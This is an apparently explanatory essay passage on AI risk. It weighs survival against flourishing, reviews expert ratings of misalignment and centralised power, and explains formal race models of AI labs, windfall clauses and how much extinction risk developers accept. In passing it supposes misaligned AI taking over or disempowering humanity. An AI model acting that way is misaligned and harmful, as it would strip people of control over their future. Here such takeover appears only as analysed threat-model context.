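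MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, prefers to compare equal percentage cuts in the two shortfalls. Flourishing is 0.9 short of its maximum, so closing 1 per cent of that gap adds 0.009 × 0.8 = 0.0072 to the value of the future. Survival is 0.2 short, so closing 1 per cent of its gap adds 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. The gain from flourishing is therefore 36 times as large. The estimates he considers reasonable give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and he thinks non-flourishing is a problem on the order of 100 times larger than non-survival.

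Switching to the second measure raises the figure from 8 to 36 because one gap is 4.5 times as wide as the other. The second measure is the better guide only if closing 1 per cent of a wide gap takes about as much effort as closing 1 per cent of a narrow one, which may be true but doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The low figure for Flourishing also depends on a demanding standard. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of what a person thinks might happen. He notes that medieval peasants dreamed of Cockaigne, a land of plenty, and would probably think that people in rich countries now live there, though those countries are far from perfect. Similarly, a world that most people today would call a utopia might score very low. Someone who would be satisfied if everyone were safe, free and comfortable could put q at 0.8, and for them a point of survival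 would be worth more once p passed 0.2. So two people can agree about the risk from AI and what is likely to follow, but disagree about priorities because one of them thinks the future could be vastly better than comfortable.

Forethought concedes that the argument doesn't hold for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If the chance of survival is 5 per cent and quality (q) is 10 per cent, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth twice as much as raising quality by one point.

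MacAskill also gives a reason why preventing catastrophe may be worth less than average figures imply. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with q at 0.19 and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with q at 0.01 and a 38 per cent risk. On average, q is 0.10 and p is 0.20. But catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so anyone who prevents one is 95 per cent likely to live there. The future they save has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.019, about a fifth of the average q. He invented the numbers to illustrate the point, but something like this could be true of AI. A society that nearly loses control of its AI through carelessness may also be careless about who controls it afterwards. MacAskill mentions a possible effect in the other direction. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than anyone now knows, AI takeover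 is more likely, but a good future could also contain more of value.

MacAskill's case for Flourishing is only partly about fair distribution. It also covers the legal rights of AI systems, the character people give them and the use of distant galaxies. He expects these subjects to be 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, because almost everyone wants to live. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay much to improve what happens in other galaxies. The distribution of money and power gets more attention, because people have always fought over it, and unions, political parties and shareholders still do. Only a narrower part of it is neglected, such as MacAskill's example of AI-enabled military coups,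 which very few people work to prevent even though many worry about autocracy.

If his case fails, he thinks it is probably because Flourishing is too hard to improve. A company can invest in alignment research on its own, but good rules for space or collective decisions usually need governments to agree. The work may also take years to have an effect, and superintelligence could arrive first. He replies that AI safety looked intractable ten years ago too, and that some chances to influence the future will disappear early.

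Bostrom and MacAskill both give most weight to the very distant future, so for them a change in distribution matters much only if it lasts. If people can easily undo an unfair division of wealth in 2050, it barely affects q on their scale. Much of the case for working on q therefore depends on lock-in, where one group's rule or values become practically impossible to reverse. The model also assumes that q is positive, because if the likely futures were worse than extinction, survival would make things worse.

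### What the formula leaves out

MacAskill's derivation starts with the value of everything that happens before 2100 and adds the value of everything afterwards. He then drops the first part because, if longtermism is true, almost all the value is in the second. Most people care about their own lives and their children's, so they should keep the first part. They might also doubt that every catastrophe is worth exactly zero. With both changes, the formula becomes

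V = n + (1 − p)q + pc

where n is the value of people's lives before any catastrophe and c is the value of what is left after one.

The harm people suffer before a catastrophe reduces n, and it is just as bad for them whatever happens later. If the police arrest the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the risk that superintelligence will kill everyone in ten years doesn't make the arrest any less harmful to him. A high p also makes n a larger share of the total. If everyone were certain to die in 2036, people could affect only how they lived until then, including how they shared what AI produced. A defender of the mootness argument could answer that catastrophe isn't certain, and that even a small cut in p protects billions of lives. That is a good reason to rank survival first, but not to disregard the earlier harm.

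Present harms may also affect p. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even without a misaligned superintelligence. It proposes ways this could happen but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research, so it gives a reason to investigate the connection but doesn't show that it is large.

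The last term, pc, covers catastrophes that spare some people. MacAskill accepts that, from many perspectives, a takeover by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. Forethought mentions a superintelligence that disempowers people but keeps them alive, as people have done with giant pandas. Less extreme disasters would leave many more survivors. If someone used AI to make a plague, for example, a country with its own vaccine factories might lose far fewer people than one without. Distributing medicine more widely would raise c, and because p multiplies c, this benefit would matter more if the catastrophe were more likely. If AI killed everyone, c would be zero however widely medicine was distributed.

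### How experts rate concentrated power and misalignment

Most of humanity would survive many of the catastrophes that experts considered in a recent study. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody took new precautions, and again assuming that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective ones.

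The study has one category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and another for misalignment. These are the average chances the experts gave of a catastrophic result:

| Risk | Without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfair benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
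| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Inequality and unemployment, another category, stood at 11 per cent even with precautions. When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the whole list, 23.5 per cent included centralised power. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

The small gap between the ratings for centralised power and misalignment means little, partly because the 95 per cent confidence interval for centralised power is wide, from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. Different groups also rated the two risks, with 80 experts claiming expertise in centralised power and 125 in misalignment. Specialists may worry most about their own subject. The centralised power category also combines the concentration of power with the unfair division of benefits, so the ratings can't show which of the two the experts feared.

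"Catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. It would therefore be wrong to use 17 or 18 per cent as p in the formula, since much of what the experts had in mind would lower n, q or c instead.

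The study is still evidence against treating distribution as a minor problem that can wait. These experts expected practical precautions to cut the risk from misalignment by nearly half and the risk from centralised power by somewhat less. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage is hard to reverse by technical means alone.

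### Whether fear of extinction takes attention from distribution

Even if distribution deserves attention, talk of extinction might be drawing some of it away, as the distraction charge implies. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence statement about extinction on the day it appeared in May 2023. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that other risks were as important and much more urgent. They thought a person with AI's help would probably be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also argued that existing systems were causing harm and were sure to increase inequality, and that people could act on this without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. In their view, the greatest dangers of technology had historically come from people who used it to gather wealth and power. The industry leaders who signed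 the statement were in the best position to do that, and the regulations they proposed would strengthen that position further.

The argument from urgency has become weaker. It assumed that runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The specialists in the Delphi study put the chance of misalignment causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at about one in six, though on a much looser definition of catastrophe. Lazar and his colleagues also said that anyone who really thought extinction was near should call for eliminating existing systems instead of trying to make them safe. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban that comes close to this.

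Lazar and colleagues' argument about power doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives or how likely extinction is. If companies write the safety rules, those rules may keep competitors out in any case. Lazar and colleagues also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems at all. That question is about who controls development, and people who fear extinction have as much reason as anyone to ask it.

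A separate complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors also made this complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. These complaints might mean that hearing about extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, or that governments and funders neglect those harms. Researchers have tested the first possibility directly.

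For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people were assigned to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

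The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the third, this increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

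One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a 0.11-point increase, which was probably noise. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

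Their evidence bears less directly on distribution. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name include bias, misinformation and job losses, and of these only job losses are clearly about who gains and who loses from AI. The participants also read a handful of headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. And participants could rate both problems as serious without giving anything up, while a foundation has to divide limited money between them and a parliament limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists funding, expertise, regulatory attention and the setting of institutional agendas as questions the experiments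 leave open.

There is also some doubt about how much public attention extinction attracts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the threat to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about survival may have to talk about jobs.

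An opinion survey can't show whether concern about extinction has changed funding or law. Researchers would need to find out which grants and bills failed, and whether they would have succeeded without talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that even if such talk increased investment in AI, it wouldn't follow that anyone neglected present harms. They accept that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation instead. But executives can do that without mentioning extinction, and companies have their own reasons to deal with harms that damage their brands. Even a careful count of grants and bills would be hard to interpret, because a law requiring developers to disclose what their systems can do might both help prevent a takeover and help the public hold developers to account.

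## How the division of the gains changes the risk in a race

If the division of AI's gains affects the chance of catastrophe, it probably does so by changing how hard developers compete. Several economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this. In each one, a few developers compete for a prize and can get ahead by taking risks, but a disaster hurts all of them. Researchers can use these models to check whether sharing the prize would reduce the risk under stated assumptions, but not to estimate how likely a real disaster is.

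### Teams that can win by skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter.

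The number μ measures how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.5, the largest possible advantage in ability helps a team only half as much as dropping every precaution, so a weak but reckless team can easily beat a strong and careful one.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", which makes it sound like hatred, but it covers anything that makes losing worse than winning:

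e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

Suppose a firm values winning at 100, losing at 0 and disaster at −100. Its enmity is 100/200, or 0.5. If a deal promised the loser benefits worth 50, enmity would fall to 50/200, or 0.25. Without a deal, enmity would also fall to 0.25 (100/400) if the firm came to value disaster at −300. So firms can become less reckless because losing gets better or because they take the danger more seriously. People who make the mootness argument mostly hope for the second.

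The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then face the same choice and pick the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the extra chance is worth εes/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the cost:

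es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, teams take every precaution and s is 1.

With two teams, μ at 0.5 and e at 1, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by two points. If both teams start from total safety, the cut gains a team 0.02 and loses it 0.005, so it is worth making. But winning becomes less valuable as safety falls, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. When s reaches 0.25, the gain from another cut no longer exceeds the loss, so the teams stop, which leaves a 75 per cent risk of disaster. With the same technology, they would stop at a risk of 50 per cent if e were 0.5, and would never start cutting if e were 0.25.

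Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. For two teams with μ at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. If the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at s, the runner-up can still win by setting its own safety at s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ, instead of the (1 − e)s it gets by losing. The runner-up does better this way only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e to stay in front.

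Lower enmity helps least when each team knows only its own capability. As e approaches zero, the formula still gives a risk of about 67 per cent. Stronger teams take more precautions here, so final scores are close together and a team can overtake many possible rivals with a small cut in safety. Real laboratories know much more about their own unreleased systems than about anyone else's, so this column may be the most realistic of the three. The effect is weaker when ability counts for more, but it is still a reason not to rely on the steep fall in the first column.

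More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, five teams with an enmity of 1 run a 90 per cent risk. Enmity would have to fall to 0.4 to reduce that risk to the 75 per cent that two teams face. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Additional competitors shift the industry's resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

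Spreading the gains among more people and spreading development among more teams can have opposite effects on the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging teams into joint projects, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances. But a merger leaves fewer people in control of the technology. Someone who wants to break up the big AI companies to make power more equal would have to show that the benefit outweighs any added risk from competition.

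### Giving away part of the prize

The best-developed proposal for sharing the gains is the windfall clause, a firm's advance promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), mainly for reasons of fairness. They wanted to support people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own and to stop a few shareholders from getting most of the benefits.

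*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models the effect of such a promise on Armstrong's race. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. The parameter w measures firms' enmity towards those causes. If w is 0, firms value a donation as much as their own profits, and if it is 1, they consider a donation as bad as a disaster.

If its AI succeeds, the winner now gets 1 − τw, made up of the profits it keeps and the value it places on its donations. A loser gets that amount minus (1 − τ)e, because the loser resents only the part that the winner keeps. The gap between winning and losing, as a fraction of what the winner gets, is therefore

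e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

The clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity (e) by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, with μ at 0.5 and e at 1. If they promise half the prize (τ = 0.5) to causes they mostly like (w = 0.2), the factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The risk of disaster falls from 83 to 70 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from about 0.08 to 0.195, even though the winner gives away half the prize, because disaster is less likely.

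The result depends heavily on w. If the firms disliked the causes and w were 0.8, the same promise would lower the risk only to 80 per cent, and each firm's expected payoff would fall to 0.07, so they would refuse to sign. They would still agree to give away everything. A winner that keeps nothing has no reason to cut corners, so the risk would fall to zero and each firm's expected payoff would be 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that the strongest clause is often the most attractive for this reason. This finding seems hard to apply to real companies, which have to offer investors a return before they can build anything.

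The clause that O'Keefe and his co-authors sketched would be much weaker than the one in the example. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's annual output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In their illustration, a firm that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profits. If τ is 0.1 and w is 0.2, the risk in the example falls from 83 to 82 per cent. The brackets were only an illustration, and O'Keefe and his colleagues weren't trying to slow a race, but a clause could help the poor a great deal while doing almost nothing for safety.

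### Whether firms would sign, and whether they would pay

A firm that signs the clause alone may put itself at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that investors would prefer competitors who had promised nothing, so the firms that cared most about the public would fall behind. Bova and his co-authors address this by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Each firm then only has to compare everyone being bound with no one being bound. But a single firm can block the whole arrangement by staying out.

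Firms have more to gain from signing when the race is more dangerous. In the example, two firms would agree to give away the entire prize as long as w was below about 0.92, so they would only need to find the donations slightly better than a disaster. In a less dangerous race, with μ at 2 and e at 0.5, they would agree only if w was below about 0.4. This assumes that firms can't earn windfall profits without risking disaster. If they think they can, the clause costs them money without making them safer.

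O'Keefe and his co-authors offer reasons to sign that have nothing to do with racing. Signing might help a firm hire idealistic researchers, please its customers and avoid harsher taxes later. It also costs little while extreme profits seem unlikely. But the cost rises as those profits seem more likely, so the firms with the best chance of winning have the most reason to put off signing.

Bova and his co-authors find that a firm would rarely regret its promise after learning how it compared with its rivals. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 1, so without a clause its safety is only 0.25. If w is 0.2, a promise of 79 per cent of the prize would be just enough to make full safety worthwhile, and would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.84. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without a clause. It would prefer not to have one,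 but its safety wouldn't depend on it.

The more serious problem comes after the race, when a firm that has built AI safely gets 1 − τw if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. A firm that owed money under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and his co-authors list ways it might avoid paying, from finding loopholes to bribing or threatening judges. They suggest giving the recipients an ownership stake in the firm, or access to any AI that would help them in court. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the proposal, warns that even in an ordinary court, the usual damages for breach of contract would probably not compensate the other party properly, which could make the agreement "practically unenforceable". A companion post, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, leaves open whether a firm could do better by defaulting and whether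 a court would order it to honour the agreement.

Firms decide how much risk to take based on what they expect the winner to do, so doubts about payment weaken the clause from the start. If every firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the winner won't pay, a promise of half the prize has the same effect as a promise of a quarter. The risk in the example then falls from 83 per cent to 79 per cent, instead of to 70 per cent.

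### The contest for the prize and the danger to others

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories might go too fast. First, a lab that arrives early is more likely to become the commercial leader, although some lab will become the leader however slowly they all go. Second, each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. When one of three labs speeds up, it considers the danger to its own business but ignores the danger to the other two.

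The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time to learn but prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize, worth 3B in the main case. The first lab to arrive doesn't automatically win the prize. A lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins it 55 per cent of the time.

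| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race for a prize of 3B | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race for a prize of B | 29 months | 49% |
| Arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for every lab | 69 months | 6% |

The second and third rows are the most relevant to distribution. Shrinking the prize relative to what every lab gets anyway cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. If the labs split the prize equally, none would gain by arriving early, so they would behave as in the third row.

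How much of the danger is due to the contest, and how much to labs ignoring part of the danger they create, depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 points between the race and the common rule. If each lab instead had to count all the danger from its own research while the contest continued, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same commercial gain. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap. If the race carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the average would be 44 per cent.

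These figures come from a scenario rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed a size for the prize, and also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research. He then set how much arriving early improves a lab's odds so that the labs in his model would choose to devote half. Impatience and the danger to others can't explain such a fast race on their own, so the contest had to make up the difference. Gan acknowledges that this largely fixes the contest's share of the incentive to race. If the period were shorter than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make his labs choose to devote half.

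The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption, in Gan's main case, that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The common rule is extreme, leaving capability research with 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

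The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, and several of Gan's other results are consistent with that direction. If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety instead of a twentieth, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk would still be 54 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule with the same spending. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

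Labs could also share their discoveries instead of their profits. If every lab published each advance immediately, nobody could get ahead. All the labs would be working on the same frontier, so each would bear the full danger of advancing it. In the model, they slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though nobody imposes it. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals, which the model doesn't cover.

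### Whether a shared danger is enough to stop a race

Two recent models differ on whether a large enough risk of disaster for everyone would stop the race no matter how the prize was divided.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Suppose AI worth V turns out to be safe with probability π, a disaster costs each firm D, deployment costs I, and the firm that comes second gets a share S of the value. The leader and the follower can then expect

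leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a firm compares leading with following. The firm deploys as soon as V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). Suppose π is 0.5, I is 1, D is 10 and the follower gets nothing. A firm will deploy once V passes 2, although it can expect to lose by deploying until V reaches 12. If D were 100, firms would still deploy once V passed 2, but they could expect to lose until V reached 102. Making the disaster worse only widens the range of V in which firms deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

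With D at 10, sharing the prize eliminates the suicide region in this model once the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent, because firms then have too little to gain by going first. Tan would also make developers liable for the harm they cause. He points out that as D grows, a firm that thinks it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry, because it believes its own victory would make the disaster less likely.

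The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the race is already under way and that, if one firm waits, its rival will deploy instead with the same chance of disaster. Holding back then does not reduce that chance, though it might reduce it a great deal if the rival would hold back too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this. Two firms can change speed at any time, and each can see what the other does. Meanwhile, safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, compares with two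 cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. Even if both would agree to slow down, the growth they gave up would be worth more to them than the safety.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back. Each will keep to a safe pace if the other does, and will race if the other races.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

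With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example between them, with a hazard of 0.9. Both firms would be better off at a safe pace, but if the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns if it keeps racing, so the race continues.

This partly supports the mootness argument. If the danger is great enough and firms know it, they may hold back out of self-interest, without any agreement on how to divide the gains. Convincing developers that they would lose everything could then do more good than a windfall clause. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. Firms would find it even easier to hold back if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

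In the model, some ways of sharing the gains would not help. A promise to give away a fixed share of profits reduces every payoff by the same proportion, so it doesn't change what firms do unless they care where the money goes. A deal that made a rival's progress less harmful could make racing more likely. If the hazard is constant and β falls from 1 to 0.5, the lower cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a hazard of 0.6, firms that had restrained each other would now race, because racing together has become more profitable. A lower α would help because a firm would gain less from being more capable. A levy with rates that rise with profits would have a similar effect.

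But danger alone may not stop firms from racing. A "low" hazard here is one that is low compared with the growth in profits, so firms may race even when disaster is likely. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms in the example race, and after five units of time there is an 86 per cent chance that disaster has struck. A leader that is far beyond what safety research can handle may keep racing even when the hazard is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. And if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, one that cheats can build a lasting lead before the others notice and respond. At moderate hazards, firms will therefore hold back only if the delay before others notice is short.

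Armstrong's model implies nearly the opposite about secrecy, because its teams choose their precautions only once. A team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners and no later chance to reward the rival for being careful. Openness is more useful when firms can keep adjusting to each other, as real ones do. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Firms between the two cut-offs would have good reason to make such statements, but so would firms that hoped only their rivals would slow down.

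### What the firms would be sharing, and with whom

The models give good reason to think that how the prize is divided can change the probability of disaster, but they differ on which divisions reduce it. Nobody has measured enmity in a real laboratory or government, and Bova and his co-authors use 0.5 as a typical value simply because it makes the race neither especially safe nor especially dangerous.

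Enmity may also be higher than the models allow. Armstrong and his co-authors mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to the other's victory, which would put e above 1, but they leave such teams out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, similarly gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, can't exceed 1. If a government would rather risk ruin than submit to a rival, the prospect of disaster does little to restrain it.

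Such a government may also want something other than money. Bova and his co-authors assume that the winner can divide the prize like cash, but a decisive military advantage is hard to divide. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands. They would even make any shares given to the public non-voting. This would reassure a rival that feared losing money, but not one that feared having to obey the winner.

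The models also count only the developers' gains and losses. The 45 per cent in Tan's example goes to the other firm, and an equal split in Gan's would be among three laboratories. Sharing with the public reduces racing only if the firms like what the public does with the money, which is what w measures. O'Keefe and his co-authors want the people who distribute the money to be politically legitimate and free from improper influence, but firms might like the results less than those of a fund they ran themselves. Three laboratories that agreed to split the world's wealth equally would have little reason to race each other, but everyone else would get nothing, so the division that reduces racing most may be far from the fairest one.

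## Who decides how much risk is taken

People outside those three laboratories would also have no say in how fast the laboratories went. Critics of the mootness argument think this affects whether people survive. The people who run AI companies stand to gain far more from success than almost anyone else, so the critics expect them to accept a higher chance of disaster than others would.

Extinction might seem to be an exception, because the people who took the risk would die too. But people who would lose the same amount can still disagree about a gamble. Suppose advanced AI would be worth G to someone if it worked, and would cost them L if it killed them. They should take the gamble only if the chance of disaster, r, is low enough that (1 − r)G > rL, or

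r < G/(G + L)

Suppose an ordinary person and the head of an AI company both value their lives at 9 units. If success is worth 1 unit to the ordinary person, they should accept a risk of death of up to 10 per cent. If it is worth 9 to the executive, counting money, fame and influence, the executive should accept up to 50 per cent. At any risk in between, the executive would go ahead and the ordinary person would want them to stop. The gap is wider for disasters that leave survivors. A company that caused a plague might lose everything it owned, but that would be a small part of the total loss.

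*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also finds that selfish actors who want to survive should take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. In the example above, an executive facing a 60 per cent risk would hold back. If a new technique cut the risk to 40 per cent, the executive would go ahead, and everyone else would face a 40 per cent risk instead of none.

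### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth. In one version of his model, people's consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it, but using the AI carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Jones works out the highest risk at which using it would still be worthwhile.

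The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income is equally welcome. If γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling, and even infinite income can't lift people above it. These are the cut-off risks:

| γ | Growth of 10% | Infinite income at once | Growth of 10% and longer lives |
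|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, so life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years. When γ is 2 or 3, this raises the cut-off far more than infinite income does, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the model the way extra income does.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. If γ is 2 or 3, a risk in that range is too high for people who would only get richer, but low enough for people who would also live twice as long. The estimate doesn't show that Amodei would accept such a risk for the gains, since he may think that other companies would take it anyway.

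Jones also finds that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, which seems to count against the critics. In a simpler version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year it runs. A person should want it to run until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. For the average American, a year of life is currently worth about six times yearly consumption. If γ is 2, the average American should want AI to run for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Someone who consumes half as much should want it to run for 11.5 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent. Someone who consumes twice as much should not want it to start.

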